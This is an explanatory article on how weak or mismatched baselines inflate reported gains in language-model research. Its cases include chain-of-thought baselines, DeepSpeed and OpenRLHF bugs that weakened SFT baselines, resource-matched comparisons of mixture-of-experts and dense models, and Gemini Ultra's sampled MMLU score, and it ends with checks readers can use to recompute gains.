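Many models ignore the request. Ariel and colleagues tested 29 open models, each with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates. On both GSM8K and MATH-500, an average of 43% of the requested answers ran past 16 tokens, and about two thirds of these long answers contained reasoning steps.

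Let w be the share of long answers, C the accuracy with chain-of-thought and F the accuracy of forced answers. If long answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought and short ones are as accurate as forced answers, the requested baseline has an accuracy of R = wC + (1 − w)F. The gain over it is then

$$C - R = (1-w)(C-F)$$

Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode switched off, gave long answers to 79% of the MATH-500 questions. Chain-of-thought raised its score by 16.0 points over the forced baseline, so the formula predicts a gain of 3.4 points over the requested baseline. The measured gain was 2.7 points.

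On GSM8K, w ranged from 0% to 100% across models, so the choice of baseline affects some models much more than others. Ariel and colleagues compared all 406 pairs of models to see which model in each pair gained more from chain-of-thought. The table counts the pairs for which the answer changed with the baseline. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Its forced baseline allowed 64 tokens because some answers are long names.

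| Test | Scoring | Pairs reversed, out of 406 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Strict | 83 |
| MATH-500 | Strict | 84 |
| HotpotQA | Strict | 142 |
| HotpotQA | Correct answers in the wrong format also count | 84 |

The 142 reversals on HotpotQA are partly due to another parser problem. Strict scoring rejects correct answers that lack a usable box. Requested answers often lack one, but forced replies already begin inside the box. Accepting other formats raised the average accuracy of requested answers from 41.8% to 49.3% and left forced answers at 51.5%. The lower count of 84, about one pair in five, is therefore a better estimate of the effect of the choice of baseline alone.

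Comparison with the requested baseline measures how much accuracy users gain by asking for reasoning instead of just the answer. Comparison with the forced baseline comes closer to measuring how much written reasoning helps compared with none at all, but it is imperfect because starting a model's reply can itself change the answer. One Qwen model seldom reasoned when asked for a bare answer, yet its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.2% to 50.7% when the evaluator began the reply for it.

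A study's conclusions can depend on which baseline it used. Earlier work had reported that larger models benefit more from chain-of-thought. On MATH-500, Ariel and colleagues found this in 7 of 8 model series with the requested baseline but in only 4 with the forced one. The choice of baseline can also affect a team that can run chain-of-thought on only a third of its models and will ask the rest for bare answers. If the team picks that third by gains over forced answers, it loses about 13 more points of accuracy per chosen model on MATH-500 than if it picks by gains over requested answers.

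## Baselines trained with faulty code

A baseline can also score several points too low because of an error in its training code, even when researchers choose a strong method and test it properly. In April 2026, Alexis Limozin, a master's student at the Swiss university EPFL, and colleagues reported that this had happened in a group of papers on training models to reason.

### Two stages or one

Researchers usually train a model first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on solutions written by a stronger model, then with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model's own correct attempts. RL mostly strengthens solutions the model can already find, while SFT can teach it new ones but may also make it imitate them superficially. Several groups therefore tried to combine the two in "mixed-policy" methods.

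*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, which gives the RL algorithm seven of the model's own attempts and one DeepSeek-R1 solution for each problem. *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposed ReLIFT, which mostly uses RL but collects the problems the model never solves and occasionally does a supervised step on them. *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposed Prefix-RFT, which gives the model the opening of a DeepSeek-R1 solution and lets it write the rest.

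All three groups trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 mathematics problems and reported beating the two-stage recipe. The table averages their published scores over the five mathematics tests that all three used. For ReLIFT, it uses the better of two versions of the two-stage baseline.

| New method | SFT only | SFT, then RL | New method's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | 44.7 | 49.8 | 52.6 |
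| ReLIFT | 49.9 | 51.3 | 52.3 |
| Prefix-RFT | 44.7 | 49.8 | 54.1 |

The supervised baselines from Yan's and Ma's groups differ by five points, which was already a warning sign because both groups fine-tuned the same model on nearly the same solutions. The difference is larger than any of the new methods' leads. Ma's group also tested LUFFY, which scored 50.6 on these five tests. With their stronger baseline, the two-stage recipe scored higher than LUFFY.

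### Gradients that never reached the optimizer

The larger of the two errors was in DeepSpeed, a library that many training programs use to save memory. A batch of examples is often too big for a graphics card, so the program splits it into K parts, computes a gradient for each part and adds up the gradients before the optimizer updates the model. To save more of the card's memory, the program can also keep the optimizer's data in the computer's main memory, a technique called CPU offloading.

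With offloading switched on, DeepSpeed copied only the first part's gradient to main memory and dropped the others, according to DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, the note that accompanies the repair. If gₖ is the gradient of part k, the optimizer should have received the first of these quantities but received the second:

$$g_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k \qquad g_{\text{faulty}} = \frac{1}{K}\,g_1$$

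Suppose the code splits each batch of 64 examples into eight equal parts but trains the model on only one of them, so 56 examples go unused. If training goes through the data three times and reshuffles it each time, an example has a (7/8)³, or 67%, chance of never being used. The program doesn't crash, and the model still improves, so the authors see no obvious sign of the error.

The faulty gradient is also too small, but this probably matters less because AdamW's scaling largely cancels a constant factor. The scaling can't recover the missing examples.

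A fix for a different error introduced this one. DeepSpeed had numbered the parts of a batch inconsistently, from 1 to 4 in the first batch and from 0 to 3 in later ones, and *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload* corrected the numbering. Someone pointed out the new error in a comment on the change, but it remained until Limozin submitted a repair.

### An average of averages

The second error was in OpenRLHF, a training program that Yan and colleagues used for their supervised baseline. When several processors share a batch, each one computes the loss on its own tokens. The program should add up all the losses and divide by the total number of tokens. OpenRLHF instead took the average on each processor and then averaged those averages. With D processors, where processor k has nₖ tokens and a total loss of Sₖ, the two calculations are

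$$L_{\text{correct}} = \frac{\sum_k S_k}{\sum_k n_k} \qquad L_{\text{faulty}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}\frac{S_k}{n_k}$$

Suppose one processor has 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, and another has 4,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.5. The correct loss is 3,000/5,000, or 0.6. The faulty code averages the two averages and gets 0.75, because it counts each token on the first processor four times as much as a token on the second.

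The weight of a token depended on which solutions happened to be assigned to the same processor, rather than on a reasonable decision such as giving short and long solutions equal weight.

### Scores after the repair

Limozin and colleagues reproduced the supervised baseline in OpenRLHF with and without the two errors. Fixing both raised its average score from 48.3 to 54.0, and most of the gain came from the optimizer fix. They then ran the whole two-stage recipe with correct code. The first two columns below are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the last is for Llama-3.1-8B. The general tests cover science and other academic subjects.

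| | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, general | Llama, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then 500 steps of RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of RL | 55.6 | 59.2 | – |
| Best mixed method | 53.2 (SRFT) | 62.5 (SRFT) | 21.5 (HPT) |

SRFT combines supervised and RL training in every step, while HPT switches to supervised training when all of the model's attempts at a problem fail. The two-stage recipe beats both on mathematics, by 3.8 points on Qwen and 22.2 on Llama. It is less clear whether SFT alone beats the mixed methods on Qwen, because Limozin and colleagues report an SFT score of 54.0 in the comparison of repairs but 52.2 in another table, and SRFT's score lies between the two.

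Doing SFT first may work so well because a model learns little in RL from problems it never solves. After correct SFT, Qwen already solved over 80% of its training problems when RL began, and Llama about 60%. In Limozin and colleagues' runs of LUFFY and ReLIFT, Qwen never reached 80%, and Llama never got above 30%.

SFT followed by 500 steps of RL scored 57.0, but it took about 14 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, roughly twice LUFFY's 6.7 × 10¹⁹, based on figures from Limozin and colleagues. The version with 50 steps scored 55.6 with only 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is better evidence that the old recipe is more efficient. However, that version used an RL learning rate five times higher than the standard one, and the rivals may also have improved with retuning.

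Fixing the code also weakens a claim about general ability. Yan and colleagues reported 57.8 for LUFFY on the three general tests and 44.8 for the two-stage recipe, and attributed the gap to the rigid imitation that SFT teaches. The corrected recipe scores 59.9. Their explanation may still be partly right, because the correctly trained SFT model scored only 24.6% on GPQA, a four-option science test where guessing would score about 25%. Fifty steps of RL raised this to 39.6%.

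### A baseline that was only badly tuned

SRFT's supervised baseline was weak for a different reason. *SRFT* (2025) followed a public recipe and trained the baseline with a learning rate of 0.000005 and a batch size of 128, while Limozin and colleagues used 0.00005 and 64. Halving the batch size doubles the number of updates for the same data, and AdamW moves each parameter by up to roughly the learning rate per update. The parameters in the SRFT baseline could therefore move only about a twentieth as far in total, ignoring differences in learning-rate schedules.

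This is unequal tuning, which fixing the code would not correct. Rerunning the baseline may not correct it either. SRFT had checked its supervised baselines independently instead of copying them, but a new run with a poor learning rate still gives a low score.

### How a low score spreads

Huang and colleagues' main table lists the same scores as Yan and colleagues' on all nine tests for SFT, RL alone and the two-stage recipe. Copying scores is a sensible way to save computation, and the two groups used the same data and starting model, but Huang and colleagues thereby used the faulty baseline to support a second claim. Prefix-RFT averages 51.8 on the six mathematics tests, which is 3.6 points above the copied two-stage score and 5.2 points below the corrected one.

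Copied scores can also look like independent confirmation. Huang and colleagues write that the strong RL baseline "in our setting" shows that their comparison is solid, although the numbers match those in the earlier paper exactly. A reader who finds 44.1 for SFT in both papers could easily think two groups had measured it. The ICML 2026 version of the Prefix-RFT paper still contains these scores, with no discussion of the errors.

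A new paper can have the same fault without copying any numbers if it uses the same software. Ma and colleagues trained their own baseline with another program, LLaMA-Factory, which also relies on DeepSpeed. In their table, the row for RL with an added supervised loss has the same average answer lengths as the SFT row on all six tests, and the same accuracy on three of them. Two separately trained models are unlikely to match so closely, so part of the row was probably copied by mistake.

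Statistical tests don't catch this kind of problem. Yan and colleagues marked LUFFY's average as significantly better than the baselines, and Huang and colleagues ran LUFFY and Prefix-RFT five times each to measure the variation. These checks can rule out luck, but not a fault in the training code that lowers the baseline in every run.

### Checking with a second program

A comparison with verl, a training program that doesn't depend on DeepSpeed for this step, revealed the errors. SFT in verl gave better results than SFT in OpenRLHF with apparently equivalent settings. Fixing both errors raised OpenRLHF's results to verl's level.

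For the optimizer error, Limozin compared four training runs: the faulty version with offloading, the repaired version, DeepSpeed without offloading, and verl. According to DeepSpeed's note, the repaired version matched the last two. This is strong evidence because the run without offloading changes only the suspect part of the code, and verl shares none of it.

Rerunning a baseline in a second program may not expose a bug in a library that both programs use. OpenRLHF, LLaMA-Factory and TRL could all run into the DeepSpeed error, so an author who got a low score in one could get the same score in another without discovering the fault.

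Similar faults have turned up since. DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step* describes a case in which the optimizer received only the last gradient instead of the first. DeepSpeed also fixed an averaging error that made runs drift apart when they divided the same total batch into parts of different sizes. Authors who have no second program to compare against could test for such an error by training briefly with the batch divided in two different ways and checking that the loss curves agree.

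Some baselines look suspicious even without such a test. In a coding experiment by Huang and colleagues, the starting model solved 35.9% of the problems in the MBPP+ benchmark, but only 6.3% after SFT. Faulty code could cause this drop, but so could unsuitable settings or answers that were cut off. Until someone finds the cause, beating that baseline is weak evidence for Prefix-RFT.

### Remaining doubts

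Limozin and colleagues reran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, with one random seed each, and took the other rival methods' scores from the original papers. Those papers used a different prompt format for Llama, which makes the 22.2-point lead over HPT less certain. The format can't explain the whole lead, though, since LUFFY and ReLIFT scored even lower than HPT when rerun, at 14.4 and 15.6.

It is also unclear how much the two errors contributed to the Llama result. Huang and colleagues' supervised baseline for Llama averages 7.1 on the five tests in that comparison, against 33.9 for the corrected one. This gap is almost five times the 5.7 points that the repairs added on Qwen, so other differences probably contributed. In Ma and colleagues' results, for example, the supervised Llama model's answers to the hardest tests average about 2,030 tokens, while the DeepSeek-R1 solutions it had learned to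 imitate average about 4,200. This suggests that a limit of 2,048 tokens cut most of the answers off.

For two of the papers, Limozin and colleagues only assume that the errors affected the baselines. Ma and colleagues haven't released their exact SFT settings, and the HPT paper gives few details of its own.

SRFT also still has its 2.6-point lead on the general tests. A mixed method might improve a model that has already had proper SFT, but none of the papers tested this, because they present their methods as replacements for the two-stage recipe. The experiments cover only mathematics training and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

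Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) also found, independently, that SFT followed by RL beats mixing the two, but they give a different reason. They argue that the mixed methods were tested with too few example solutions, around 46,000, and that large-scale SFT leaves more room for RL to improve the model afterwards. Limozin and colleagues' results suggest that 46,000 solutions are already enough for the two-stage recipe to outperform mixed methods on mathematics, if the optimizer receives all of them.

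## Unequal data, model size and compute

A new system can also beat a baseline because it is larger, was trained on more text or used more compute. Goodman complained in 2001 that language-modelling papers reported lower perplexity than a trigram model's without mentioning that the new model almost always needed much more memory, more time or both.

By his very rough estimate, his own full combined model would have been 32 times the size of a trigram model. Moving from trigrams to 5-grams at least doubled the size, word clusters multiplied it by nearly four, and sentence mixtures with skipping multiplied it by about four again. He never built the full model, but worked out which counts his test and tuning texts would need and stored only those, in about 1.5 gigabytes.

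Martin and colleagues cut speech-recognition errors by 12% relative to a fair baseline. Most of their improvements were resource-intensive, making the language model four times as large and increasing its processor time 32-fold. Goodman thought that larger gains were probably available with fewer resources, for instance by letting the recogniser consider more candidate sounds, and that extra training text might have helped as much. He gives no experiment to support this and admits that the criticism also applies to his own work. Still, the comparison lacks a baseline in which the old system gets the same extra resources as the new one.

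### What to hold equal

A resource-matched comparison gives both systems the same amount of a stated resource, such as parameters, training tokens, arithmetic operations, running time or money. The choice of resource matters little for two models of the same design. Nearly all large language models are transformers, and in an ordinary ("dense") transformer every token uses every parameter. Training one with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly

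$$C \approx 6ND$$

operations, so two dense models that match on any two of these quantities also match on the third.

This relationship doesn't hold for some other designs. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. If each token uses a fraction r of the model's N parameters, training on D tokens takes about 6rND operations. With r = 0.2, the model needs a fifth as many operations as a dense model with the same number of parameters trained on the same text, or can be trained on five times as much text with the same number of operations. A Universal Transformer, by contrast, reuses the same parameters in every layer, so it has few parameters but does many operations with each.

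*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) compared the Universal Transformer and the mixture of experts with ordinary transformers. The Universal Transformer looked efficient when measured by parameters but inefficient when measured by operations. The mixture of experts looked inefficient for its size but efficient in operations and speed. An author can therefore make either design look efficient by choosing which measure to report.

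The same thing happens in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025). All the models below have 2.15 billion parameters, and the mixture-of-experts models use about 20% of their parameters per token. The scores are bits per character on held-out text, so lower is better.

| Held equal | Dense | Mixture of experts | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
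| Training operations (9.4 × 10²⁰) | 0.4921 | 0.4857 | Mixture |
| Training text (114 billion tokens) | 0.4808 | 0.5013 | Dense |
| Running time, if the mixture does 57% as many operations per second | 0.4808 | 0.4857 | Dense |

In the first row, the mixture was trained on 4.6 times as much text as the dense model. In the second, training the dense model took 4.8 times as many operations. The third row is a hypothetical comparison of the better score of each design, and 57% is the speed at which those two runs would take equally long. The scenario is plausible because mixtures typically use the hardware less efficiently, and Li and colleagues trained the higher-compute dense model to allow for this.

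Which row matters most depends on which resource is scarce. The second is more relevant to a developer who is running out of good text, and the third to one who rents processors by the hour. During training, comparing models at equal cost is close to comparing them at equal running time, but once a model is in use, the cost of answering users can matter more. Dehghani and colleagues cite estimates from NVIDIA and Amazon that 80% to 90% of machine-learning computation goes into running finished models.

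### Matching several resources at once

Li and colleagues also tried to match parameters, operations and text all at once by training the mixture on the same text several times. The first three models below have about 6.5 billion parameters, and all four used about 2.8 × 10²¹ operations.

| Model | Different training tokens | Times read | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 68 billion | 1 | 0.4736 |
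| Mixture | 68 billion | 4.6 | 0.4590 |
| Mixture | 316 billion | 1 | 0.4543 |
| Dense, half the size | 125 billion | 1 | 0.4684 |

The mixture wins even when all three resources are equal. But requiring equal size puts the dense model at a disadvantage, because 68 billion tokens is only about 10 per parameter, half the usual compute-optimal amount. The half-size dense model in the last row beats the full-size one with slightly fewer operations. For a developer limited only by computation, the smaller model is the stronger baseline, and using it cuts the mixture's lead in the third row by about a quarter.

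Repeating the training text also did more harm than one would expect from the bits per character. On MMLU, a four-option test of academic knowledge, the fine-tuned mixture scored 32.9% if it had been trained on fresh text and 24.6% if it had been trained repeatedly on the smaller set, where guessing would score about 25%.

Similar matching is possible for looped transformers, which send each token through some of their layers more than once. *SMELT* (2026) describes one that has 12 layers but does 18 layers' worth of computation. Other changes to its design brought it within 3% of its baseline in operations per token, 0.4% in parameters and 4% in the memory it needs for long texts. Because of these changes, the two models differ in more than the loop.

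Equal operation counts don't guarantee equal running times. In *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026), some variants of an unusual network ran several times slower than a standard one with nearly the same number of operations, because their code was not optimised. Comparing them under a time limit would penalise the idea for its unoptimised code. Extra work at each step also reduces a speedup measured in steps, as with Muon and SOAP. The model in *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) matched its baseline's quality in 1.93 times fewer training steps, but was only 1.64 times faster because each step took about 17% longer.

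The best choice is probably to match the resource that the new design is supposed to save. *N-vium* (2026) introduces a transformer that can produce a token before all its layers have run, which makes it faster to use but means it takes more compute to train. Its dense baseline therefore had more training steps, to match the number of training operations, and a depth at which it generated text at about the same speed. In one pair, the new model had a perplexity of 16.25 against the baseline's 16.51. This gain is small, about 0.02 bits per token, but extra training compute and slower generation can't explain it.

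### Equal size, unequal training

Results tables often group models by number of parameters, which can hide large differences in training. SmolLM2-1.7B averages 66% on 11 language tests. *open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reports 67% for a model of the same size trained with about one eleventh as many operations. EuroLLM-1.7B scored 52%, while a model that Nezhurina and colleagues trained with one thirteenth as many operations scored 57%. But EuroLLM's developers trained it for many European languages, and the tests are mostly in English.

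Models trained on the same number of tokens can still differ in the quality of their data. Nezhurina and colleagues trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter design on 300 billion tokens from different collections, changing only the text. The average score was 57% with FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, and 47% with the English part of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text. A new architecture trained on FineWeb-Edu would therefore seem to beat a baseline trained on Common Corpus by ten points, even if the architecture made no difference.

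### How much of BERT's lead came from its main idea?

BERT became famous in 2018 for beating two earlier pretrained models, ELMo and GPT-1, by wide margins. Its main new idea was to hide about 15% of the words in a text and train the model to fill them in from the words on both sides, whereas GPT-1 predicted each word only from the words before it, and ELMo combined one network that read forwards with another that read backwards.

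BERT also had more training text than the other two models. ELMo used LSTMs instead of a transformer, and its users kept the pretrained network fixed instead of fine-tuning all of it for each task. In *On "Scientific Debt" in NLP*, Nityasya, Wibowo and colleagues (2023) removed these differences by giving every model BERT's 3.3 billion words of text, the same tokenizer and a transformer with 110 million parameters. They also fine-tuned every model completely and tried 42 combinations of settings and random seeds per task. The scores are averages over eight language tasks from the GLUE collection.

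| Model | Published | Rerun, 1 million steps | Rerun, 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1 | 78.0 | 74.8 |
| ELMo | 70.3 | 76.8 | not tested |
| GPT-1 | 74.4 | 75.4 | 74.3 |
| Forward and backward GPT-1, combined | not tested | 76.3 | 75.9 |

BERT's lead over ELMo shrank from 8.8 points to 1.2, and its lead over GPT-1 from 4.7 to 2.6. So most of the lead over ELMo came from the transformer, the extra text and full fine-tuning, all of which were available to a stronger version of ELMo. The lead over GPT-1 may be 3.2 points rather than 2.6, because the GPT-1 rerun's score of 87.4 on one task, MNLI, may be a misprint for 82.4. The printed score is higher than that of even the larger version of BERT, while combinations that included the rerun scored under 84.

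The shorter runs show that models given the same amount of text can still learn from different amounts of it. BERT learns only from the words it has to fill in, whereas GPT-1 learns from every word. After 200,000 steps, BERT scored only 0.5 points higher than GPT-1 and 1.1 points lower than the combined forward and backward models.

However, the combination consists of two full-size networks, each trained for the full number of steps, so it has about twice BERT's parameters and takes about twice the computation to train. The same applies to the rerun of ELMo. A BERT trained for 400,000 steps would be a fairer comparison for the combination in the last column, and it might well score higher. Doubling the size doesn't fully explain the combination's strong results, since two forward models together scored only 75.6 in the long runs.

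### Thirty-two answers against one

Developers can also spend extra computation when a model answers questions. The simplest way is majority voting, which Google used for Gemini on GSM8K. If a question has two possible answers and each attempt is right with probability p, a majority of three independent attempts is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

Taking a majority vote over three independent attempts raises a 70% success rate to 78% but lowers a 30% rate to 22%, so voting helps only on questions the model already tends to get right. Some papers count a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the success rate of a single attempt. With ten attempts, a success rate of 30% becomes 97%. Users get that benefit only if they can recognise the correct attempt, for example by running a program's tests.

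When Google announced Gemini on 6 December 2023, in *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023), its largest version was Gemini Ultra. The technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gives Ultra's accuracy on MMLU as 90.04% and the previous best result, from GPT-4, as 86.4%. Ultra had sampled 32 written solutions per question. If enough of them agreed, the most common answer counted, and otherwise the program used the model's single most likely answer without written reasoning. GPT-4's 86.4% came from a prompt with five worked examples and one answer. The report's results table also contains the two matched comparisons:

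| | Five examples, one answer | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 83.7% | 90.04% |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 87.29% |

Gemini Ultra beats GPT-4 by 2.8 points when both models use 32 samples and trails it by 2.7 when both give one answer. Neither matched comparison shows Ultra ahead by as much as the headline gap of 3.6 points. The claim that Ultra was the first model to pass the human-expert score of 89.8% also depends on the sampling. The procedure may have suited Ultra better than GPT-4, since Google designed it for its own model and it added 6.3 points to Ultra's score but 0.9 to GPT-4's.

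### Groups of agents on a fixed budget

Comparisons between groups of agents and a single model raise the same problem. In such a group, several copies of a language model divide up a task, criticise each other's answers or pass notes along a chain. Together they usually generate much more text than one model would, so a better result may come from the extra computation rather than the teamwork.

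Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and multi-agent systems the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes as reasoning before its final answer. They tested five kinds of multi-agent system with four models, on questions that require combining several facts. The table compares the single agent's average accuracy with that of the best multi-agent system at each limit.

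| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Best of five groups |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

Above 100 tokens, the single agent is slightly ahead of the groups or practically level with them. If anything, the comparison favours the groups, because the best of five was picked after the results were known and the token limit doesn't count the notes that agents have to read. The single agent also used far fewer of its permitted tokens.

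Tran and Kiela support the result with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, including its own reasoning, and M the messages that a group derives from C. Then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about the other. Summarising a text can't add information about the answer. But the theorem concerns an ideal reader who makes perfect use of C, and real models don't. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, a chain of agents did better than the single agent. With 30% replaced, the single agent was still ahead.

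The study is good evidence that groups of agents have no general advantage on short factual questions. It didn't test agents that use tools, and it matched tokens rather than time. Agents that work in parallel can finish sooner than one agent that writes the same number of tokens, so a group might still do better under a time limit.

### Closed models as baselines

Researchers can match a baseline's data, model size and compute only if they know them, and developers of commercial models often keep them secret. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) notes that most well-known commercial models have no published figure for the number of operations used in training. Google's Gemini report gives parameter counts only for the two small Nano versions and describes the training data only in general terms, as web documents, books, code and other media.

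Training data alone can decide a comparison. Google measured 92.3% for GPT-4 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. A hundred extra training steps on web pages related to the test's training set raised Gemini Ultra's score to 96.0%. Google chose not to use that score, but outsiders can't check whether GPT-4 or any other closed baseline was trained on similar pages.

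Even the computation spent on an answer can be hard to control. Tran and Kiela's figures imply that, with a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, the open model Qwen3 used an average of 761 tokens as a single agent and 797 as a chain of agents. For the closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash, visible reasoning averaged 262 tokens for the single agent and about twice as many, 530, for the chain. The single agent still answered more questions correctly, 33.1% against 28.7%.

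This also casts doubt on the groups' large lead at 100 tokens. The best group, in which two agents debate, led by about 14 points on the Gemini models but by only 2 on the two open ones. Much of its advantage may therefore come from reasoning that the limit did not restrict.

The researcher Anna Rogers argued in 2023 that a model can't be a required baseline unless it is "open and reasonably reproducible", a rule Willison quotes in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*. The rule makes sense for claims about cause, because if a model trained with a new method beats GPT-4, nobody can tell whether the method, the data or the model size made the difference, so reviewers who demand that comparison learn little from it.

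Anyone with an account can use a closed model, so a paper that recommends its own system for practical work but leaves out a better commercial one has a straw-man baseline. For that recommendation, the closed model's accuracy, speed and price on the day of the test matter more than its training budget. A paper that also claims its method is better needs a second, open baseline with the same data and computation.

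## How a reader can check and correct a comparison

Readers can find many of these faults without running a model, using the paper, its appendix and a few other papers that report scores for the same baseline. The checks below start with the quickest, and the first two alone can show that a claimed gain is too large.

### Seven checks

1. Find the strongest alternative known at the time. Read the related-work section beside the main results table, then look at papers from the year or two before. It is a warning if the text describes a good method that the table leaves out, or if the abstract gives the gain over a weaker row than the best one. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, point out that authors usually choose their own competitors unless the field has an obvious champion. Leech and colleagues add a subtler case, in which authors compare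 their own model after fine-tuning with someone else's before it.

2. Look up the baseline's score elsewhere, in its original paper, its developer's report and later papers. If the sources differ by more than the claimed gain, something is wrong with at least one of them. The five-point gap between two groups' supervised baselines was a sign of this kind. Scores that match to the last decimal are probably copies and don't confirm each other.

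3. Compare the test conditions. The evaluation appendix should give the test text, tokenizer, prompt, temperature, output limit and scoring program for both systems. A footnote saying that the baseline's score comes from another paper is a warning. Leech and colleagues report that Llama-65B scored about 30% lower on MMLU with one common evaluation program than with two others, because of very small differences in how the prompt was formatted.

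4. Look for additions on one side only, such as a cache, a majority vote or adaptation to the test text. The ablation table should have a row for the new system without the new idea, and it is a warning if that row is missing.

5. Compare the tuning budgets. The hyperparameter appendix should list the number of settings tried and their ranges for each method. Warnings include default settings for the baseline, a single learning rate for both methods, and a best value at the very end of the range, since a better one may lie beyond it.

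6. Compare parameters, training text, computation and running time. A paper that matches only one of these may have chosen the one that suits its method. Model names are not a safe guide to size, since Gemma-7B has 8.54 billion parameters.

7. Compare the gap with the noise between runs. The table or its caption should give the number of runs and their spread. A single run is a warning, and so is the best of several. Leech and colleagues cite an image classifier that gained a spurious 1.82% because someone picked the best of 10,000 random seeds.

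For the last check, suppose that runs of the same method have a standard deviation of s, and that the paper averages n runs of the new method and m of the baseline. The standard error of the gap is

$$\text{SE} = s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}}$$

If two methods are each run three times and the scores of each have a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the difference between their means is 0.82 points. A one-point gain is then 1.2 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

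A comparison is easier to check when the paper reports how each method was tuned and how the results change with the resource held equal. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compares two optimizers, Muon and AdamW, using 23 candidate settings for each and five matched seeds for the chosen settings. When both optimizers used the same amount of data, Muon had a lower test loss in all 20 main pairs. At equal running time, AdamW was 3% to 7% better on language, measured by the average loss over the whole run. Muon's calculations took up more than half of the training time. The models had at most 34 million parameters and the code was not optimised, so the result at equal time may not hold for larger models. Because the paper reports both comparisons, readers can use the one that fits their situation.

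### Recomputing the gain

A reader who finds a stronger baseline can correct the published gain. In bits, the gain over the strong baseline is the gain over the weak one minus the gap between the two baselines:

$$\log_2\frac{PP_{\text{strong}}}{PP_{\text{new}}} = \log_2\frac{PP_{\text{weak}}}{PP_{\text{new}}} - \log_2\frac{PP_{\text{weak}}}{PP_{\text{strong}}}$$

Suppose a paper reports a perplexity of 96 against a baseline of 120, and a better baseline would have scored 102.

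| Comparison | Perplexity | Reduction | Bits per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak baseline to new method | 120 to 96 | 20% | 0.322 |
| Weak baseline to strong baseline | 120 to 102 | 15% | 0.234 |
| Strong baseline to new method | 102 to 96 | 5.9% | 0.087 |

A reader can subtract the reductions in bits, apart from rounding, but subtracting the percentages (20 − 15) gives 5% instead of the correct 5.9%. A reader who has only the percentages can calculate the correct figure from what is left after each reduction, as 1 − 0.80/0.85.

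A reader can correct an accuracy gain by subtracting the percentage points the baseline gains from better tuning, but speedups have to be divided. If a new optimizer is twice as fast as a poorly tuned AdamW, and tuning makes AdamW 1.6 times as fast, the remaining speedup is 2/1.6, or 1.25. This works only if both speedups are measured at the same target loss.

### When the rule fails

The rule assumes that all three scores were measured under the same test conditions. If the strong baseline's 102 came from a paper with a different vocabulary, the subtraction would combine differences between the methods with differences between the tests. The correction to the gains from random rewards had this weakness, because the higher starting score came from a different prompt.

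A reader can sometimes work around this problem if the other paper also tested the weak baseline. Suppose it reports 150 for the weak baseline and 127.5 for the strong one. Neither number belongs in the table above, but the 15% reduction can serve as an estimate. The estimate may be off because the gap between two methods can change with the amount of training data, as it does for smoothing methods.

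The recomputed gain correctly shows whether the published system beats the strong baseline, but it can also understate the value of the new idea if the new method would itself improve with whatever makes that baseline strong. The neural model of 2000 is the clearest case, because it contained the same weak trigram it was compared with.

In the example, suppose the strong baseline is the weak one with better smoothing. If the new method already provides everything the smoothing does, adding smoothing changes nothing, and the gain stays at 0.087 bits. If the two are independent, smoothing lowers the new method's perplexity by the same 15%, from 96 to 81.6, and the gain over the strong baseline is again 0.322 bits. The true gain will usually lie between these figures, but it can fall outside them if the two techniques interfere with each other or strengthen each other, as longer n-grams and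 Kneser-Ney smoothing do.

### Goodman's test for overlapping gains

A method's place in that range depends on how much its benefit overlaps with the other technique's. Goodman tried to measure this overlap for the grammar-based structured language model. He suspected that word clusters already provided much of the same information, since grammatical categories are themselves groups of similar words.

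A reader can test whether two models contain different information by mixing their predictions and seeing whether perplexity falls. If it doesn't, the models may still contain different information, because mixing can also fail when one model is much better than the other. Goodman found this when he combined the structured model with a much better one, a Kneser-Ney trigram with a cache. The best mixture gave almost all the weight to the better model, and perplexity hardly fell, although he had assumed that the two had little in common.

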